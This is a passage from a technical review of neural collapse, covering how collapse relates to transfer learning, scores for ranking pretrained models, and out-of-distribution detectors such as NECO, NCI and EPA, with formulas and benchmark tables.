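Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, suspected that the tunnel was partly a product of small experiments. Masarczyk and colleagues had used only fully connected and convolutional networks on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and had not controlled for data augmentation, which can itself improve transfer. Harun and colleagues also objected to a definition of the tunnel that ignores transfer accuracy, and instead measured the effect with probes on new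 classes. They trained the same 17-layer VGG network on the same images at two resolutions. The tunnel ran from layer 9 to layer 16 at 32 by 32 pixels, but only from layer 13 to layer 16 at 224 by 224. They concluded more broadly that high-resolution data with many classes greatly reduces the compression. However, the tunnel in the higher-resolution network still included the last layers, where people usually take features from.

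### Tests on larger pretrained models

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) asked whether the geometry of the source classes could predict transfer before anyone sees the new task. They trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10 with many settings of the learning rate and weight decay. All the networks reached over 99% training accuracy and between 88% and 95% test accuracy, but the results of linear probes on CIFAR-100 varied widely between networks.

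Two measures, effective dimension and utility, predicted these differences well. Both come from a theory about how few random dimensions are enough to keep two clouds of features linearly separable. The effective dimension roughly counts the directions of variation within a class that matter for the separation. The utility ranges from 0 to 1 and falls towards 0 as classes shrink to points. Networks with a lower value of either measure had more compressed classes and transferred worse. NC1 was a weaker and less consistent predictor in this sweep.

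Chou and colleagues then compared older and newer sets of weights for 20 architectures from the PyTorch library. The newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy. They predicted that the version with the higher effective dimension and utility would transfer better, and made no prediction where the two measures disagreed or the difference was within the measurement error. This left 14 architectures, each tested on nine new datasets. The prediction was right in 92 of these 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in 37% of comparisons over the full set of architectures, and in 32% of the same 126, by a count from their table. Other geometric measures, including the NC1 value, did about as well here, with success rates between 62% and 76%.

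For ten of these architectures, all convolutional, the older weights scored better on the measures. Moving these ten to the newer weights changed their average probe accuracy as follows.

| Target dataset | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| Cars | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Aircraft | 40.7 | 26.9 |

The pattern matches Kornblith and colleagues' results, with a small gain on pets and large drops on kinds of vehicle that ImageNet hardly distinguishes. But it is not independent evidence about collapse, because the newer training recipes often include label smoothing, one of the losses Kornblith and colleagues had already found to transfer worse, along with stronger augmentation and other changes.

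The prediction was usually wrong for the large vision transformers. It was right on one dataset of nine for the largest, ViT-H/14, and on four for ViT-L/16. The newer ViT-L/16 weights had the biggest drop in effective dimension of any model in the comparison, from 9.56 to 6.49, yet accuracy rose from 45.5% to 55.8% on aircraft and from 84.2% to 87.2% on cars. In these pairs, both versions were first pretrained on a huge collection of hashtagged photographs. Only a linear layer was then trained on ImageNet's classes in the older version, while the whole network was trained on them in the newer one. Fine-tuning on 1,000 classes evidently compressed the features without removing the information needed to classify aircraft and cars, and may have added something useful. It is unknown whether the scale of the first pretraining explains this.

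Compression also predicts worse performance only on new classes. When Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with, for example, noise or fog, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance. The ten classes were the same, so detail within a class was of little use. As with other pretrained networks, fine-tuning eventually brought the older and newer weights to similar accuracy, though networks with the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

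### What incomplete collapse leaves behind

The 20% ceiling applies only if the features of a source class become identical. If they only shrink toward their class mean, the subclasses within them need not become harder to separate. Suppose that "animals" and "objects" have means a distance 1 apart, and that within "animals" the cats and dogs have means 0.2 apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The CDNV of cats and dogs is $0.05^2/0.2^2 = 0.0625$. If all distances within each source class shrink by a factor of ten, the source CDNV falls a hundredfold. The cats and dogs are now 0.02 apart with a standard deviation of 0.005, so their CDNV is still 0.0625. A linear probe could separate them just as well as before, but it would need larger weights.

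More generally, Xu and Liu point out that an invertible linear transformation of the features does not change the lowest loss a linear probe can reach, provided the probe's weights are not penalized. Transfer therefore suffers when training reduces the difference between cats and dogs faster than it reduces the scatter among cats. Training on the source labels does not reward keeping that difference, but it does not always remove it.

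Some of the detail survives in directions that NC1, the usual measure of collapse, leaves out. Xu and Liu tracked the within-class spread of a ResNet-50's features during training on ImageNet. The spread fell steadily along the directions in which the class means differ but grew in all the others. The final layer does not have to use those other directions, so spread there does not raise the training loss unless something penalises the features themselves. A network can therefore look almost fully collapsed by NC1 while its features still vary a good deal within each class.

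The choice of measure can even reverse the apparent link with transfer. In another set of ResNet-50s, Xu and Liu varied the strength of a penalty on the cosine similarity of features within a class. Three existing measures, the NC1 ratio among them, now correlated with transfer in the opposite direction from the temperature experiment. Their own measure,

$$\text{VCI} = 1-\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T^{+}\Sigma_B)}{\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_B)}, \qquad \Sigma_T=\Sigma_W+\Sigma_B,$$

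kept the same sign in both sets, with less collapse accompanying better transfer. It is unaffected by invertible linear transformations, like the probe. Two sets of networks with one architecture are not many, but they are enough to show that "more collapsed networks transfer worse" can be true or false of the same networks depending on the formula.

The number of labeled examples may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Compact features help when there are only one or five images per class, but a linear probe fitted to thousands of images can ignore irrelevant spread and benefit from the detail that less collapsed features retain. Galanti and colleagues tested the few-shot case, while Kornblith and colleagues fitted probes to much larger training sets. Neither group varied collapse and the number of labels together, so this explanation remains a conjecture. *Directional Neural Collapse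 Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) partly supports it, arguing that few-shot transfer from networks pretrained without labels requires low spread only along the directions that separate the new classes.

Deliberately limiting collapse during pretraining tests its effect on transfer more directly than any of these correlations. Li and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that preventing a certain amount of within-class collapse improved transfer, according to *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026). Too little collapse could also hurt transfer. An untrained network has plenty of variation within each class, as Chou and colleagues note, and it transfers poorly.

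## Can collapse on the target data guide the choice of a pretrained model?

Collapse on the source data is an unreliable guide to transfer, and outsiders often cannot measure it because the pretraining data are private. Measuring collapse on the target data requires only running the new labelled dataset through the frozen network once. Several groups have used target collapse to rank pretrained models, assuming that a model whose features already cluster by the new classes will suit the new task.

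### Ranking models without training them

The surest way to find the best model is to fine-tune every candidate. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) tried 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each of the 11 models in the usual benchmark set, which took 220 training runs per dataset. A transferability score replaces these runs with one number per model, computed from the frozen features and the target labels.

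Researchers judge such a score by comparing its ranking of models with their ranking by fine-tuned accuracy. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of model pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. A $\tau$ of 0.56 means 78% of pairs are in the right order. Most papers use a weighted version, $\tau_w$, in which pairs involving the best models count for more.

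### Lower NC1, higher accuracy

In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of data augmentation and adversarial training (training on images altered to cause mistakes). They fitted linear probes to the frozen features on CIFAR-10 and on datasets of aircraft, textures and pets. Networks with lower NC1 on CIFAR-10 had higher probe accuracy on all four datasets. Public ImageNet models showed the same pattern when NC1 and accuracy were measured on the same target dataset.

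For the CIFAR-100 networks, however, the correlation faded when Li and colleagues measured NC1 on the same dataset as the accuracy. If target collapse measured how well a network suits a particular task, NC1 on aircraft should predict accuracy on aircraft better than NC1 on CIFAR-10 does. The CIFAR-10 value may have reflected the general quality of the pretraining. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation, that NC1 is less sensitive when it is large.

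The correlation also held across the layers of a single network. Li and colleagues fitted a probe to the output of each block of a ResNet-34 and each layer of a vision transformer, with CIFAR-10 as the target. Accuracy rose almost linearly as NC1 fell, regardless of the layer's depth. They therefore recommend taking features from the layer with the lowest target NC1 instead of always using the last layer. This fits the earlier finding that the last layers can discard detail that a new task needs.

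Another experiment applied the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to several datasets. Probe accuracy was higher on datasets with lower NC1. Because the experiment used only one model, it shows that NC1 tracks the difficulty of a dataset, but not that NC1 can be used to choose between models.

### Fine-tuning one layer

Li and colleagues conjectured that transfer accuracy is highest when fine-tuning makes the last-layer features as collapsed as possible on the target training data. Their method, skip connection layer fine-tuning, has four steps:

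1. Choose one block in the middle or later part of the network, such as layer 8 of 12 in a ViT-B/32 vision transformer.
2. Freeze the weights of all the other blocks.
3. Add the chosen block's output directly to the last-layer features, averaging over image positions and padding with zeros where the sizes differ.
4. Train the chosen block and a new linear classifier on this sum.

This trains 6.5% to 8.2% of the parameters. The table gives test accuracy, with NC1 on the target training data in brackets. "One layer" is the same method without the skip connection.

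| Model and target | Linear probe | One layer | One layer, skip connection | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 85.4 (1.81) | 94.6 (0.29) | 95.1 (0.19) | 95.3 (0.04) |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 65.4 (18.40) | 79.1 (3.44) | 79.0 (2.40) | 79.6 (0.06) |
| ResNet-50, aircraft | 44.8 (19.84) | 72.0 (2.71) | 72.6 (1.23) | 83.5 (0.25) |
| ResNet-50, textures | 68.9 (3.54) | 72.6 (1.14) | 73.5 (0.65) | 75.2 (0.25) |
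| ResNet-50, pets | 90.9 (1.49) | 92.0 (0.56) | 92.1 (0.39) | 86.3 (0.12) |
| ViT-B/32, aircraft | 50.7 (17.90) | 73.2 (4.75) | 73.2 (4.97) | 74.6 (3.33) |
| ViT-B/32, textures | 74.9 (1.99) | 77.5 (1.02) | 77.8 (1.13) | 77.4 (0.97) |
| ViT-B/32, pets | 92.7 (0.66) | 93.3 (0.33) | 93.5 (0.37) | 93.5 (0.14) |

The method beats the linear probe in every case. It is also at most two points behind full fine-tuning, and sometimes ahead, except with ResNet-50 on aircraft, where it is 11 points behind. With only a few images per class, it overfitted less than full fine-tuning, which could then do worse than a linear probe.

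The evidence that collapse causes the gain is weaker. Nearly all the gain comes from training one layer. Li and colleagues added the skip connection to deepen collapse, but it contributes only 0.3 points on average. On the vision transformer, the skip connection slightly raised NC1, yet accuracy stayed level or improved.

Full fine-tuning gave the lowest NC1 in all eight rows but the highest accuracy in only six. On pets, the fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 had less than a third of the skip-connection network's NC1 but was almost six points less accurate. Li and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay on CIFAR-10 and reused them elsewhere, which may have hurt full fine-tuning on pets. Even so, this result contradicts the conjecture. Once fine-tuning changes the features, a network can lower its training NC1 by memorising the target images.

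### The Variability Collapse Index

Xu and Liu's Variability Collapse Index (VCI), $1-\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T^{+}\Sigma_B)/\operatorname{rank}(\Sigma_B)$, compares the between-class covariance with the total covariance $\Sigma_T$. It runs from 0, when every feature equals its class mean, to 1, when the class means coincide. The formula comes from fitting a linear probe by least squares to labels coded as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Xu and Liu proved that with $K$ equally large classes, the smallest possible loss is

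$$\frac12-\frac1{2K}-\frac{1}{2K}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T^{+}\Sigma_B).$$

When $\Sigma_B$ has its usual rank of $K-1$, this simplifies to $\frac{K-1}{2K}\,\text{VCI}$. VCI is therefore the lowest training loss a linear probe can reach on the data used to compute VCI, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

VCI corrects two faults in NC1, one of which is numerical. NC1 divides by the between-class spread in each direction, so a direction in which the class means hardly differ can dominate the total. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of $\Sigma_B$ was about 0.002. If the within-class variance in that direction were 0.1, it would add $0.1/0.002=50$ to the trace in NC1. In VCI, the same direction would contribute $0.1/0.102=0.98$, and no direction can contribute more than 1.

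The other fault is that NC1 ignores noise that a linear probe can cancel. Suppose two models each turn a picture of a cat or dog into two numbers, with the cats' mean at $(1,0)$ and the dogs' at $(-1,0)$. Then $\Sigma_B$ has a single nonzero entry, a 1 in the top left corner, and NC1 is half the within-class variance of the first number. The error rates below assume Gaussian noise.

| | Model A | Model B |
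|---|---|---|
| Within-class variance of each number | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Within-class correlation between the numbers | 0 | 0.9 |
| NC1 value | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| VCI | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Error of the nearest-mean rule | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| Error of the best linear probe | 2.3% | 0.06% |

NC1 ranks model A first, which is right for a nearest-mean rule. But in model B, the second number predicts most of the noise in the first, even though it contains no information about the class by itself. A probe can subtract 0.9 times the second number from the first, which cuts the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.095. VCI accounts for this and ranks model B first.

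VCI can fail on small datasets. If a model has at least as many feature dimensions as there are labelled images, a least-squares probe can usually fit every label exactly, which makes VCI zero however poor the model is. With 1,000 labelled images and 2,048-dimensional features, for example, VCI could not rank models without regularisation or a reduction in dimension.

Xu and Liu did not report how well VCI ranks models on target data, but such results exist for a closely related measure, the H-score, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2019. The H-score is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_T^{-1}\Sigma_B)$. For a given balanced dataset, the rank of $\Sigma_B$ is normally the same for every model, so VCI and the H-score produce the same ranking.

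### Fair Collapse

NC1 is an average, so it can be low even when two classes overlap. In *Unleashing the Power of Neural Collapse for Transferability Estimation*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2023) proposed Fair Collapse (FaCe) to correct this. FaCe has two terms. The first, $C$, is NC1 with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The second, class fairness ($F$), measures whether each class overlaps equally with all the others.

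To compute the fairness term, they treat each class $i$ as a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. The overlap of two classes is $B_{ij}=e^{-D_{ij}}$, where

$$D_{ij}=\tfrac18(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_i-\mu_j)+\tfrac12\ln\frac{|\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|\Sigma_i||\Sigma_j|}},\qquad \Sigma=\tfrac12(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_j).$$

A softmax turns each class's overlaps into proportions, and the fairness score is the average entropy of those proportions:

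$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{B_{ij}/t}}{\sum_{m}e^{B_{im}/t}},\qquad F=-\frac1K\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij},\qquad t=0.05.$$

Finally, they rescale $C$ and $F$ to run from 0 to 1 across the candidate models and add them. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison, and one very poor candidate can compress the rescaled $C$ values of all the others into a narrow range.

If every pair among three classes overlaps by 0.1, each class overlaps equally with the other two and $F=\ln 2=0.69$. If one pair overlaps by 0.3 and the others not at all, $F$ falls to 0.24. These figures leave out each class's overlap with itself, which is always 1. The published formula includes it, and at $t=0.05$ that term dominates, so both values of $F$ fall almost to zero and the model with the uneven overlaps scores slightly higher. With or without that term, $F$ is largest when all the classes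 coincide, so it is informative only alongside $C$.

Ding and colleagues tested FaCe on 15 ImageNet models with seven target datasets, and on 21 ResNet-50s that differed in pretraining data and loss function, with three target datasets. They compared it with several other methods. LEEP and NCE use the labels that a model's original classifier gives to the target images. GBC models each class as a Gaussian and adds up the overlaps between classes. LogME measures how well a linear model fits the labels, averaged over plausible weights to limit overfitting. The figures are the average $\tau_w$ between each method's scores and the models' accuracy after fine-tuning.

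| Score | 15 ImageNet models | 21 ResNet-50s |
|---|---|---|
| FaCe | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| NC1 term alone | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Fairness term alone | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| NCE | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| GBC | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| H-score (same ranking as VCI) | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| LogME | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| LEEP | 0.11 | −0.24 |

FaCe does best in one pool and LogME in the other. Adding the fairness term improves on plain NC1 by 0.07 in the first pool and 0.02 in the second. The H-score does slightly worse than plain NC1 in both, so the corrections in VCI do not help here. VCI's theory concerns probes on frozen features, but these accuracies come from networks whose features changed during fine-tuning.

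A third pool contained 30 models pretrained on various datasets. On this pool, FaCe had a $\tau_w$ of 0.62, and the NC1 term alone had 0.59. The published rank correlations for the other methods duplicate their Pearson (linear) correlations, so only the Pearson correlations can be compared. FaCe had 0.78 and GBC had 0.77.

These averages combine very different results across targets. For the ImageNet models, FaCe's $\tau_w$ was 0.90 on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet, and above 0.8 on both CIFAR datasets. It was 0.33 on bird species and 0.10 on traffic signs, where no other score exceeded 0.20. The scores worked best on images similar to the pretraining data and gave little help with traffic signs, which look least like that data.

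### A fixed list does better

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Pre-trained Models Are from Neural Collapse on the Target Dataset*, report higher correlations with the neural collapse transferability index (NCTI). They reduce the features to 64 dimensions and use linear discriminant analysis, a classifier based on class means and a shared covariance, to give each image a probability for every class. NCTI then adds three terms, each rescaled across the candidates:

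- the spread of the probabilities within each class, with a minus sign;
- the sum of the singular values of the feature matrix, which is larger when features vary in many directions, as a stand-in for how easily they could form the SELI arrangement;
- the average probability given to the correct class, as a measure of how well a nearest-mean rule would work.

On the usual 11 models and 11 target datasets, NCTI averaged a $\tau_w$ of 0.726, compared with 0.663 for SFDA (a slower score based on class separation) and 0.539 for LogME. Of NCTI's terms, within-class spread, which is the closest to NC1, contributed least. The singular-value term, which rewards variation rather than collapse, was the best single predictor for these models. NCTI's success is therefore weak evidence that within-class collapse predicts transfer performance.

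In *Assessing Pre-Trained Models for Transfer Learning Through Distribution of Spectral Components* (2025), Zhang, Shu and colleagues raised the average slightly, to 0.739. They split the features into groups by singular value and weighted each group by how well a nearest-mean rule worked on it. They also argue that scores computed from frozen features can be unreliable when the target differs greatly from the source, because fine-tuning then changes the features most.

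Singh and colleagues question whether this benchmark tests anything specific to the target. Seven of the 11 models are ResNets and DenseNets of different sizes, and ResNet-152 ranks first on eight of ten datasets. They ranked the models once, mostly from large to small, and used that order for every dataset. Its average $\tau_w$ was 0.91, against 0.57 for LogME, the best of the six scores they tested. They did not test NCTI, but its published results on the same six datasets average 0.77. Singh and colleagues knew the typical results when they chose the order, so 0.91 overstates how well an order chosen without that knowledge would do. Even so, an order that is the same for every dataset should not beat scores designed to measure how well a model fits the target data.

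Without the four largest ResNets and DenseNets, every score fell below 0.6 on all the datasets except textures and pets. The size of a difference in score was also a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. On pets, a LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy difference of 0.5 or 2.5 points.

Results from medical imaging are mixed. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) found a Kendall's $\tau$ of about 0.83 for LogME on two surgical video datasets, better than the H-score. TransRate, a score based on mutual information, tended to rank the stronger models lower. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (2026) uses LogME, the H-score, GBC and NLEEP (a variant of LEEP) as baselines for classification, but not FaCe or NCTI.

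### Separability predicts transfer by itself

A low NC1 value on labelled target data means that the classes are far apart relative to their spread. A linear probe can usually separate such classes easily, which is enough to explain why NC1 correlates with probe accuracy. For VCI the link holds by definition, because the index is a rescaled probe loss. Pretraining that teaches a network to tell cats from dogs will lower its NC1 on cats and dogs and raise its accuracy on them, but the lower NC1 does not cause the higher accuracy.

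An example from Xu and Liu shows that NC1 can change while the quality of the features does not. They start with two-dimensional features that have unit within-class variance in both coordinates and class means that differ only in the first. Adding the second coordinate to the first doubles the trace in NC1. This step is reversible, so a linear probe does equally well on either set of features, but ranking models by NC1 would favor the original set.

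The practical alternative to a collapse score is therefore a linear probe tested on held-out target images. Li and colleagues defend NC1 on the grounds that a probe's training accuracy can mislead, because the probe may overfit. In their CLIP experiment, training accuracy had no clear relation to test accuracy, while NC1 did. But anyone with enough labels can set some aside and measure test accuracy directly, and fitting a probe takes little compute once the features are computed. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Wang, Luo and colleagues include a held-out probe among the methods they compare, so their results do not show that a collapse score adds anything to a probe's held-out accuracy.

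The case for collapse scores is stronger when labels are too scarce to set any aside. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, NCTI needed only ten images per class to match the best results that other scores achieved. For very large collections of models, neither approach is practical. *ModelLens* (2026) estimates that tens of thousands of models are available, too many for even one forward pass each, so its system chooses among them without running them on the target data.

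## How do detectors use the collapsed geometry to spot unfamiliar inputs?

A network trained to recognise ten kinds of animal will also label a photograph of a bus as one of the ten, sometimes with high confidence. OOD detection aims to flag such an input before anyone relies on the answer. Several detectors do this by checking how well an input's features fit the collapsed geometry of the training features. They run on a trained network without changing its weights, so its classification accuracy stays the same.

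### Scores and thresholds

A detector of this kind computes a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$, accepts the input as familiar if $s(x)\geq\tau$, and flags it otherwise. The threshold $\tau$ is usually the value that accepts 95% of held-out images from the training classes, so choosing it requires no unfamiliar examples.

FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better, and a random score gives 95%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so a random score gives 50% and a perfect one gives 100%.

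A good FPR95 can still mean many false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar and FPR95 is 27%, a strong result on ImageNet. The detector flags about seven of the ten, along with about 50 familiar inputs.

The familiar inputs in these tests are new images, which, as Hui and colleagues found, form much looser clusters than training images do.

Newer detectors are compared with several older scores. The softmax score is the network's highest class probability. The energy score is $\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$, where $z_c$ is the score of class $c$ before the softmax. The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) measures the distance from a feature to the $k$-th closest training feature. ViM combines the energy with the length of the feature's component outside the main subspace of the training features.

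### NECO and the main subspace

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, measure how much of a feature's length lies inside that subspace. They find the $d$ directions along which the training features vary most, the principal components, and project onto them with a matrix $P$. The score is

$$\text{NECO}(x)=\frac{\|P\,h(x)\|}{\|h(x)\|}.$$

If features are three-dimensional and the first two axes span the subspace, the feature $(3,4,0.5)$ has length 5 inside the subspace and about 5.025 in total. Its score is the ratio of these lengths, 0.995. The feature $(1,1,2)$ has length $\sqrt2$ inside and $\sqrt6$ in total, so it scores 0.577 and is more likely to be unfamiliar.

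NECO relies on NC1 and NC2, which together confine the variation among training features to $K-1$ directions. Its ratio doesn't depend on the classifier vectors or on where in the subspace a feature falls, so a feature halfway between two class means gets the full score of 1.

For vision transformers, Ben Ammar and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by the largest class score, which restores information about the classes. The table shows each factor's contribution, measured by average FPR95 over five unfamiliar datasets, for networks trained on ImageNet.

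| Network | Ratio alone | Largest class score alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 33.8 | 33.1 | 27.5 |
| SwinV2 | 62.4 | 67.2 | 59.2 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 88.8 | 67.5 | 63.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.8 | 78.2 | 71.4 |

The product of the ratio and the largest class score does better than either factor alone on all four networks, so the geometry helps. But the ratio alone beats the largest class score only on SwinV2, and on DeiT it is close to random. Ben Ammar and colleagues suggest that a simplex of 1,000 classes doesn't fit into the 768 feature dimensions of a ViT, and that DeiT's training by distillation may hinder collapse. Neither reason applies to the ResNet-50, which has 2,048 dimensions.

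Detectors used this idea before it was linked to neural collapse. ViM used $\|h-Ph\|$, the length of the part of the feature vector outside the main subspace. Since $\|Ph\|^2+\|h-Ph\|^2=\|h\|^2$, that length and $\|h\|$ together determine the NECO ratio. NuSA, a detector from 2020, uses the space spanned by the classifier vectors instead of the main subspace of the features. The two spaces are the same under exact collapse. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 39.1% for NECO and 40.7% for NuSA.

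### The claim that unfamiliar inputs become orthogonal

NECO works only if unfamiliar features fall largely outside the subspace. To explain why they should, Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed a fifth property of collapse, NC5. As training proceeds, the mean feature $\mu_{\text{OOD}}$ of the unfamiliar data becomes perpendicular to the mean of every training class:

$$\frac{\langle\mu_k,\mu_{\text{OOD}}\rangle}{\|\mu_k\|\,\|\mu_{\text{OOD}}\|}\to 0\quad\text{for every } k.$$

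NC1 to NC4 describe only training examples, so they don't determine where a network maps unfamiliar inputs. Two networks could map every training image to the same collapsed points, yet one could map a picture of a bus outside the subspace while the other maps it onto the mean for "horse". The unconstrained features model can't determine this either, because it leaves out the inputs.

NC5 is therefore an empirical claim. Ben Ammar and colleagues tested it by training a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the other CIFAR dataset and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) as unfamiliar data. At intervals during training, they computed the average absolute cosine between the class means and the mean of the unfamiliar data. This cosine fell towards zero, and ended lower for the ViT than for the ResNet. For a pretrained ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet, it was already 0.2 or less at the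 start and fell only slightly. A small cosine isn't by itself evidence of collapse, since two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

The more serious weakness is that NC5 concerns only the average of the unfamiliar features. Suppose two classes have means $(1,0,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$, and that half the unfamiliar features are $(1,0,0.1)$ and half are $(-1,0,0.1)$. Their mean, $(0,0,0.1)$, is perpendicular to both class means, so NC5 holds exactly. But with the first two axes as the subspace, each unfamiliar feature has a NECO ratio of 0.995, the same as the familiar-looking feature in the earlier example.

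Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that NC1, NC2 and NC5 together give the mean unfamiliar feature a score of zero. The theorem assumes NC5, so it cannot explain why NC5 holds, and they point out that it doesn't cover individual inputs. The published proof also uses the false lemma that perpendicular vectors stay perpendicular when projected onto the main subspace. For example, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$ are perpendicular, but both project to $(1,0)$ on the first two axes. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because under exact collapse the main subspace lies within the span of the class means, so a vector perpendicular to all the class means has no component in that subspace.

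The evidence for individual inputs comes from plots of ViT features along the first two principal components. In these plots, the CIFAR-10 classes form separate clusters and the unfamiliar images gather near the origin. This supports the method, but the plots show only two of the nine directions that ten collapsed classes span, so an image that appears near the origin could be far from it in the other seven.

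The choice of $d$ is another reason for caution. Ben Ammar and colleagues picked the value with the lowest FPR95 separately for each unfamiliar test set, which a user facing unknown inputs could not do. They report that results change little once $d$ is large enough, and suggest keeping the components that explain 90% of the variance. The selected values also fit poorly with the theory, since they ranged from 40 to 250 for CIFAR-10, where the simplex has only nine dimensions.

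### Closeness to the classifier vectors

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, use the final layer as well. For training examples, NC1 and NC3 together give $h-\mu_G\to\lambda w_c$, where $c$ is the predicted class and $\lambda$ a positive scale factor. Their detector, NCI, scores an input by

$$s(x)=\cos(w_c,\,h-\mu_G)\,\|w_c\|+\alpha\|h\|_1,$$

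where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's coordinates. The first term picks out a cone around each classifier vector, with a wider cone for classes whose vectors are longer. In a three-class simplex, a centred feature halfway between two classes is 60 degrees from each classifier vector. Its cosine is 0.5, compared with 1 for a fully collapsed feature. NECO gives both the full ratio.

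Liu and Qin also tried the Euclidean distance between the centred feature and $\lambda w_c$. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this distance had an average AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 84.4% for the cone score. They attribute the gap to errors in estimating $\lambda$ for a network that has not fully collapsed.

The second term uses the observation that unfamiliar features tend to be shorter than training features. Liu and Qin derive this from NC2, arguing that training features must move away from the origin to form a simplex, while nothing pushes unfamiliar features outward. The argument is loose because a simplex can have any size and its centre is the global mean, not the origin.

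The length term helps in practice on the ResNet-50, where length alone reached an AUROC of 78.9%, the cone score 84.4%, and the two together 88.6%. Adding length to KNN raised its AUROC from 82.4% to 86.4%, so the gain isn't specific to collapse. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the length term made no difference. Liu and Qin tuned $\alpha$ on images of random noise, without using data from the unfamiliar test sets.

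NCI also takes little compute because it needs only the global mean and the classifier vectors. It took 6.8 milliseconds per ImageNet image, about the same as the softmax score, compared with 9.6 for NECO and 10.3 for KNN.

### The angle to the subspace

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *EPA*, return to the subspace and measure a feature's angle to it:

$$\theta(x)=\arccos\frac{\|P(h-o)\|}{\|h-o\|},\qquad o=-W^{+}b.$$

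This angle is the arccosine of the NECO ratio, except that the origin is $o$ instead of 0. With $o=0$, the features from the earlier example make angles of 5.7 and 54.7 degrees with the subspace. EPA then adds the entropy of the class probabilities, $H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, which is high when the probability is spread across classes. The final score is $\beta\theta+H$, with $\beta$ calculated from training data. Here, a higher score means a less familiar input.

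EPA draws on all four patterns. NC1 and NC2 justify the subspace, as in NECO. The equal angles of NC2 and the nearest-mean rule of NC4 imply that familiar inputs get confident predictions, so EPA includes an entropy term. NC3 and NC4 justify the new origin $o$, the shortest vector at which every class score is zero, if such a point exists. Under collapse, the line from $o$ to the global mean is perpendicular to the directions in which the class means differ. Measuring from $o$ therefore makes familiar features longer, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this reduces the angle between those features and the subspace, also measured from $o$.

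Averaged over three ImageNet networks and four unfamiliar datasets, FPR95 was 39.3% for the angle alone, 57.6% for entropy alone and 31.9% for the two combined. With the global mean as the origin, the combined score's FPR95 rose to 39.9%. Moving the origin away from the global mean therefore lowers FPR95 about as much as adding entropy to the angle does.

### Near and distant inputs

Unfamiliar data can resemble the training classes closely or hardly at all. A network trained on CIFAR-100 learns to recognise pickup trucks, and the trucks in CIFAR-10 share many of the features it uses to do so. The house numbers in SVHN share far fewer. The table below shows results from Ben Ammar and colleagues, and each cell gives FPR95 on near inputs, then on distant ones. For the CIFAR networks, the near inputs come from the other CIFAR dataset and the distant ones from SVHN.

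| Training data and network | Energy | ViM | NECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 58.7 / 29.7 | 63.8 / 27.4 | 57.8 / 20.4 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 83.8 / 90.8 | 90.1 / 67.3 | 85.7 / 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 5.9 / 0.2 | 4.9 / 0.8 | 4.8 / 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 26.4 / 15.7 | 26.1 / 26.3 | 23.4 / 15.5 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 41.3 / 17.9 | 38.7 / 18.7 | 36.3 / 16.2 |

On the ResNets, NECO's advantage is almost entirely on distant inputs. On the ViTs, it leads by at most a few points, and some of that lead could come from choosing $d$ separately for each dataset.

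Liu and Qin ran a wider comparison on networks from standard libraries. The figures below are their FPR95 results, averaged over two near datasets and three or four distant ones. Scale is a recent detector that rescales each feature before computing the energy.

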